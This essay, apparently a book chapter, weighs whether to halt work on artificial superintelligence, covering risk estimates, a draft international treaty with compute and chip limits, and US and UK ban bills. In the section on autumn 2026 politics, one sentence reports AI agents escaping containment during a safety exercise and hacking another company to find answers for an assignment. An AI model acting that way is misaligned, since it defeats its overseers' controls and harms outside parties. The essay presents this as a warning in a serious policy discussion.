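The people building advanced AI can't excuse the risk they impose on everyone by claiming to be unaware of it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects some of their statements. Amodei has put the risk of a civilization-wide catastrophe at between 10% and 25%, which could include disasters that leave survivors. Altman has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Growiec and Prettner remark that these leaders have kept building anyway.

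Many AI researchers share the company heads' view of the risk. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus were less worried, and as of March 2026 they put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with about three percentage points of that from AI.

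The dispute became much more public in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who works to reduce that risk as the leader of Anthropic's alignment science work, then gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the risk of extinction within a decade, though he judged current models to be low-risk. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) describes both statements. Hubinger's two judgements are compatible if most of the danger comes from more capable models that don't exist yet. But his estimate of the extinction risk is more than five times Aaronson's Faust parameter.

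By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio urged others to quit too, in a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

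Häggström suggests several reasons why people keep working toward superintelligence despite the risk. They may think that someone else will build it if they don't, or that their own company would build it more safely than its rivals. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI. Employees may also be too confident of solving alignment in time, or may respond to ordinary commercial pressure. Häggström thinks all of these reasons play a part but don't excuse the behaviour.

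The best argument for staying at an AI company is that careful people can make a dangerous project safer. If one researcher's work lowered the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point, it would save 800,000 lives on average. But if the researcher also helped the company move faster, and that raised the risk by the same amount, the benefit would disappear. Nobody can measure effects this small, so well-meaning employees can easily overestimate the good they do. If everyone who worries about extinction resigns, though, the decision to launch may be left to the people who worry about it least.

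## Whether the world could stop short of superintelligence

An employee who resigns or a company that gives up can't stop others from building superintelligence. A government could forbid it to all the companies under its laws, and enough governments together might forbid it everywhere. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition that would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the plan had "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people have signed it. The supporters include Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

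The second condition is close to the democratic consent that Häggström wants. The first is hard to apply because the statement sets no acceptable level of risk and no test of consensus. A short public statement can omit these, but a treaty would have to specify both. If 80% of scientists put the extinction risk at 0.1% and the rest put it at 20%, many people would call that a broad consensus, but the average estimate would be about 4%.

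### A draft treaty

MIRI's technical governance team drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would promise not to build superintelligence or allow work that brought it materially closer. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell before training whether a model will be able to do that, so the draft's practical limits apply to compute.

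Under the draft, training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. A developer would need approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, but not for those below 10²². For models that already exist, the draft bans further training runs of more than 10²³. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ is a thousand times the draft's 10²⁴ limit. The next table shows how the draft's rules would apply to training new models on the scale of familiar ones.

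| Model | Approximate training compute (FLOP) | Training another of this size |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 3 × 10²¹ | Allowed |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| ESM3, a protein model (2024) | Just over 10²⁴ | Banned without an exemption |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Banned |

People could keep using existing models that exceed the treaty's main limit. MIRI's team counted between 50 and 100 of these by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them, so recalling them all would be impossible. The treaty would therefore keep general AI at roughly its present level instead of returning it to the level of GPT-3.

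Much of the useful work described earlier could continue. The narrow models used in the antibiotic search would probably fall below the limits, and today's general models could still read papers and prove theorems. The coalition could also exempt medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴, which might allow a model like ESM3. But developers could not train better general models, so Amodei's virtual biologist would never exist unless today's agents can already do that work.

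The restrictions would also hamper smaller projects. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse. The coalition's staff would also have supervised access to all the training data. If a group of European hospitals wanted to train a model of this size on patient records, it would have to let foreign officials see the records, and the United States or China could block the project because of a dispute with the other.

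### Checking that nobody cheats

Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips to a declared site that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. But a university with three standard eight-chip servers in one building would have to give them up or move them.

The limit on clusters helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at full speed. They would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, two years to reach 10²⁴, and 40 years to repeat the training of GPT-4. To train faster, a cheat would have to secretly link many small clusters, and the coalition would look for these using sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

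Better algorithms would weaken these limits, just as they would weaken Aguirre's cap. The draft agreement cites evidence that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, after five years the limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about a fifteenth of one chip to give the same protection, which is less computing power than a good gaming computer has. One invention can also bring several years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

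MIRI's team therefore wants to ban both large training runs and research on more capable general AI. It thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and it would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. If a country broke the rules or refused to join, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the work by other means.

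The team acknowledges that a halt would have major drawbacks. The world would go without useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. Governments could also abuse the power to track chips and researchers. The halt might last for decades, until alignment researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years and experts agreed that their methods worked.

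MIRI's draft may already be too lenient. Its purpose was to halt progress before AI could automate AI research, but by August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research. If existing models are dangerous, governments would have to control how people run them as well as limit the training of new ones. MIRI's team says this would need more invasive measures than the draft contains.

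### The politics of autumn 2026

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. Their ban would be permanent, whereas the *Statement on Superintelligence* and MIRI's draft both describe conditions for lifting a ban.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Because matching human performance is enough, the bill would ban AGI too. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) instead describes the definition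 as AI that exceeds human ability. The difference matters because a prosecutor could argue that the best agents of 2026 already match people across a broad range of tasks.

The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that "advanced" means trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Of the models in the table above, only GPT-4 exceeds that threshold. Companies would later need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison.

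Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill's compute threshold would still allow AlphaFold and most other narrow tools. But Roll Call also describes a ban on systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people or to help design biological weapons. Today's general models have shown some ability to deceive, so this ban could cover many more systems than the pause, depending on how the department applied it.

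Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". But the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that takes the danger seriously, asked for a more measured approach. Cappelletti thought the bill unlikely to pass in a Congress controlled by Republicans. The Democrats then won the November midterm elections. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that one congresswoman responded by calling for a ban. Unless the present Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. Trump, who told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", could still veto it.

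Britain has a similar bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. It would ban AI that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the authorities, and would require the government to seek a global ban. The bill defines the banned AI by what it could do to a state, so it would leave more room for a machine that only matched a skilled worker. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law without government support.

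Andrea Miotti, who leads ControlAI, argued in TIME on the day of the American bill's launch that governments should act before there is another warning (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). He had earlier proposed national bans first, then an international agreement to halt superintelligence everywhere and restrict the technologies that lead to it, as California Insider reports in *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. Sanders has pointed to one such warning, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for an assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

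Miotti's argument for acting early is strong if humanity might not survive the first disaster, or if chips will soon be too widespread to track. But voters and governments usually accept heavy restrictions only after they have seen serious harm.

### Three ways to pause

One company, one government or many governments together could decide to pause. The leading company could stop for as long as its lead lasted. A government could impose a moratorium on every company in its territory. Only a pause by international agreement could last for decades.

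MIRI's team estimates that the United States could pause alone for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China paused together but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

How much these pauses would help depends on how fast safety research progresses. If it progressed at the rates Bostrom assumes once a system is ready to launch, a 50% risk of extinction would fall to about 37% after three months, 33% after six months and 25% after two years. A national pause would then achieve most of the risk reduction of a two-year international one. But if alignment takes decades, as MIRI expects, six months would make little difference.

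Timing also matters, because a country can use up its lead only once. If the United States used its six-month lead in 2027 to study models that were not yet dangerous, it might have no lead left by the time it built a dangerous one.

### How stopping could fail or do harm

One of Bostrom's concerns is that research would move elsewhere if it were banned. Companies could go abroad if only one country had a ban, and a ban that exempted armed forces could let them continue the work in secret, where outside scientists could not check its safety. MIRI's draft forbids governments as well as companies to do the work, but it can't guarantee that inspectors would find a hidden laboratory.

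He also warns that algorithms and hardware could keep improving during a pause. Suppose a treaty limits the size of training runs for five years but allows everything else to continue. If algorithms improved threefold each year and chip performance per dollar rose 49% a year, the same budget would go about 1,800 times as far by the end. Once the limit was lifted, developers could make several years of progress in one jump, with little chance to learn from the systems in between.

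A sudden jump in capability after a five-year pause would be worse than a gradual rise to the same level, but the pause would still have delayed progress. Training compute for leading models has been growing fivefold a year. At that rate, compute and algorithms together would have improved about 760,000-fold over the five years without a pause. Most of the jump after a pause would also come from better algorithms. If a ban on research worked, better chips alone would bring only a sevenfold improvement.

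A third problem is the power needed to enforce a halt. Under MIRI's draft, officials would watch data centres and question scientists, and a government could use the same powers against its critics. The team replies that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, since perhaps one to ten people might control it. This is a fair answer if superintelligence would otherwise arrive soon and obey its owners. It is weaker if superintelligence is many decades away, because people would then live under surveillance all that time for little gain.

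Finally, a temporary pause could become permanent. In the draft, the United States and China must agree on any change of policy, so either could keep the halt in place after the danger had passed. A country that had fallen behind might do so to stop its rival from regaining the lead. Officials and companies that benefited from the rules might also resist ending them. If AI short of superintelligence couldn't treat ageing, everyone now alive would eventually die without a treatment that superintelligence might have provided.

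The same rule would make the halt hard to strengthen. The head of the coalition's technical body could lower the compute limits in an emergency, but only for 30 days unless both countries approved. If algorithms improved despite the research ban, either country could block the tighter limits needed to offset the improvement.

### Amodei's case for going on

Amodei takes the danger of powerful AI seriously but thinks that stopping is impossible. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he discusses AI that turns against people, terrorists who use it to make weapons, governments that use it to seize total power, and mass unemployment. In his view, the method is so simple that powerful AI emerges almost by itself from enough data and compute. If one company stopped, others would build it nearly as fast, and if all the companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries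 would carry on. He sees no way to persuade those countries to stop and no real way to make them keep a promise to do so.

He wants democracies to deny authoritarian countries advanced chips and the machines that make them, which could slow those countries down for a few years. Democracies could use that time to build powerful AI more carefully while staying ahead, with common rules to keep their own companies from racing each other.

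If others will build superintelligence anyway, a careful company has a reason to try to build it first. Suppose the extinction risk would be 10% if the careful company built it and 30% if a careless rival did. If the careful company had an even chance of winning, joining the race would lower the average risk from 30% to 20%.

But joining also adds a competitor, which may push everyone to hurry. If the extra pressure raised both risks by ten percentage points, the average would return to 30%, and the careful company would not have reduced the risk by joining. The companies' history makes this a serious possibility. Distrust of rivals led to the founding of OpenAI and then Anthropic, so there are now three leading developers where there might have been one. Every company that thinks it is the careful one can also make the same argument for joining.

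In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing. In February Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow AI development if other countries slowed down too. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, includes both statements. They suggest that the main obstacle for both men is distrust of their rivals, which inspections could reduce.

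### Whether others would really build it

Critics of the race argument reply that very few companies can make the necessary chips. Amodei's plan depends on this, because democracies can't deny chips to their rivals unless they control the supply. If they can control it for a few years to win a race, they could use the same control to help enforce a halt. A halt would be harder, though. A few countries can restrict exports without China's consent, but a halt would also need China to open its data centres and the United States to give up its own progress.

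Most AI chips come from Taiwan, which could not easily join a treaty as a separate state because China claims it as its territory. Taiwan accepts inspections of its nuclear facilities without belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the draft agreement suggests a similar arrangement for chips. Even if governments controlled new chips, they would still have to find the many that companies have already bought.

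A second reply is that countries have limited dangerous technologies before. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has 191 members, and inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities. Countries also banned blinding laser weapons in advance, much as a treaty would ban superintelligence before anyone had built it. In the 1920s the naval powers scrapped dozens of warships to meet agreed limits.

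These examples show that rivals can accept inspections and give up weapons they already have. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. A treaty that fails four times can be a success if the aim is to keep the number of nuclear states low, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, one failure to prevent it might be enough to cause extinction. Blinding lasers were also easy to give up because they had little value, while companies and armies expect far more from AI.

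The strongest reply is that a superintelligence nobody can control would be as dangerous to the country that built it as to its rivals. Sanders compares the situation to the 1980s, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev negotiated a nuclear treaty despite their governments' hostility. Whether this shared interest is enough depends on how large each government thinks the risk is and what it expects the other to do.

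Suppose a government values winning the race safely at 100, a halt by both countries at 60, a safe victory by its rival at 20, and extinction at 0. If it is sure its rival will stop, it does better to build superintelligence when the extinction risk is below 40% and to stop when the risk is higher. But if it expects its rival to build superintelligence regardless, it does better to race for an even chance of winning than to accept certain defeat, whatever the extinction risk, unless joining the race would itself make extinction much more likely.

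A government might therefore race even if it thought superintelligence would probably kill everyone. For both governments to stop, each one's leaders must be convinced of the danger and able to see that the other has stopped. Trump's remark about winning suggests that he isn't yet convinced of the danger, and MIRI's team judged in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

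Governments could take smaller steps first. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, has called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. MIRI's team likewise proposes starting with measures that build trust and let each country see what the other is doing. Inspectors could learn to count chips and check training runs while both countries were still free to build, so the governments would know whether the checks worked before they had to rely on them.
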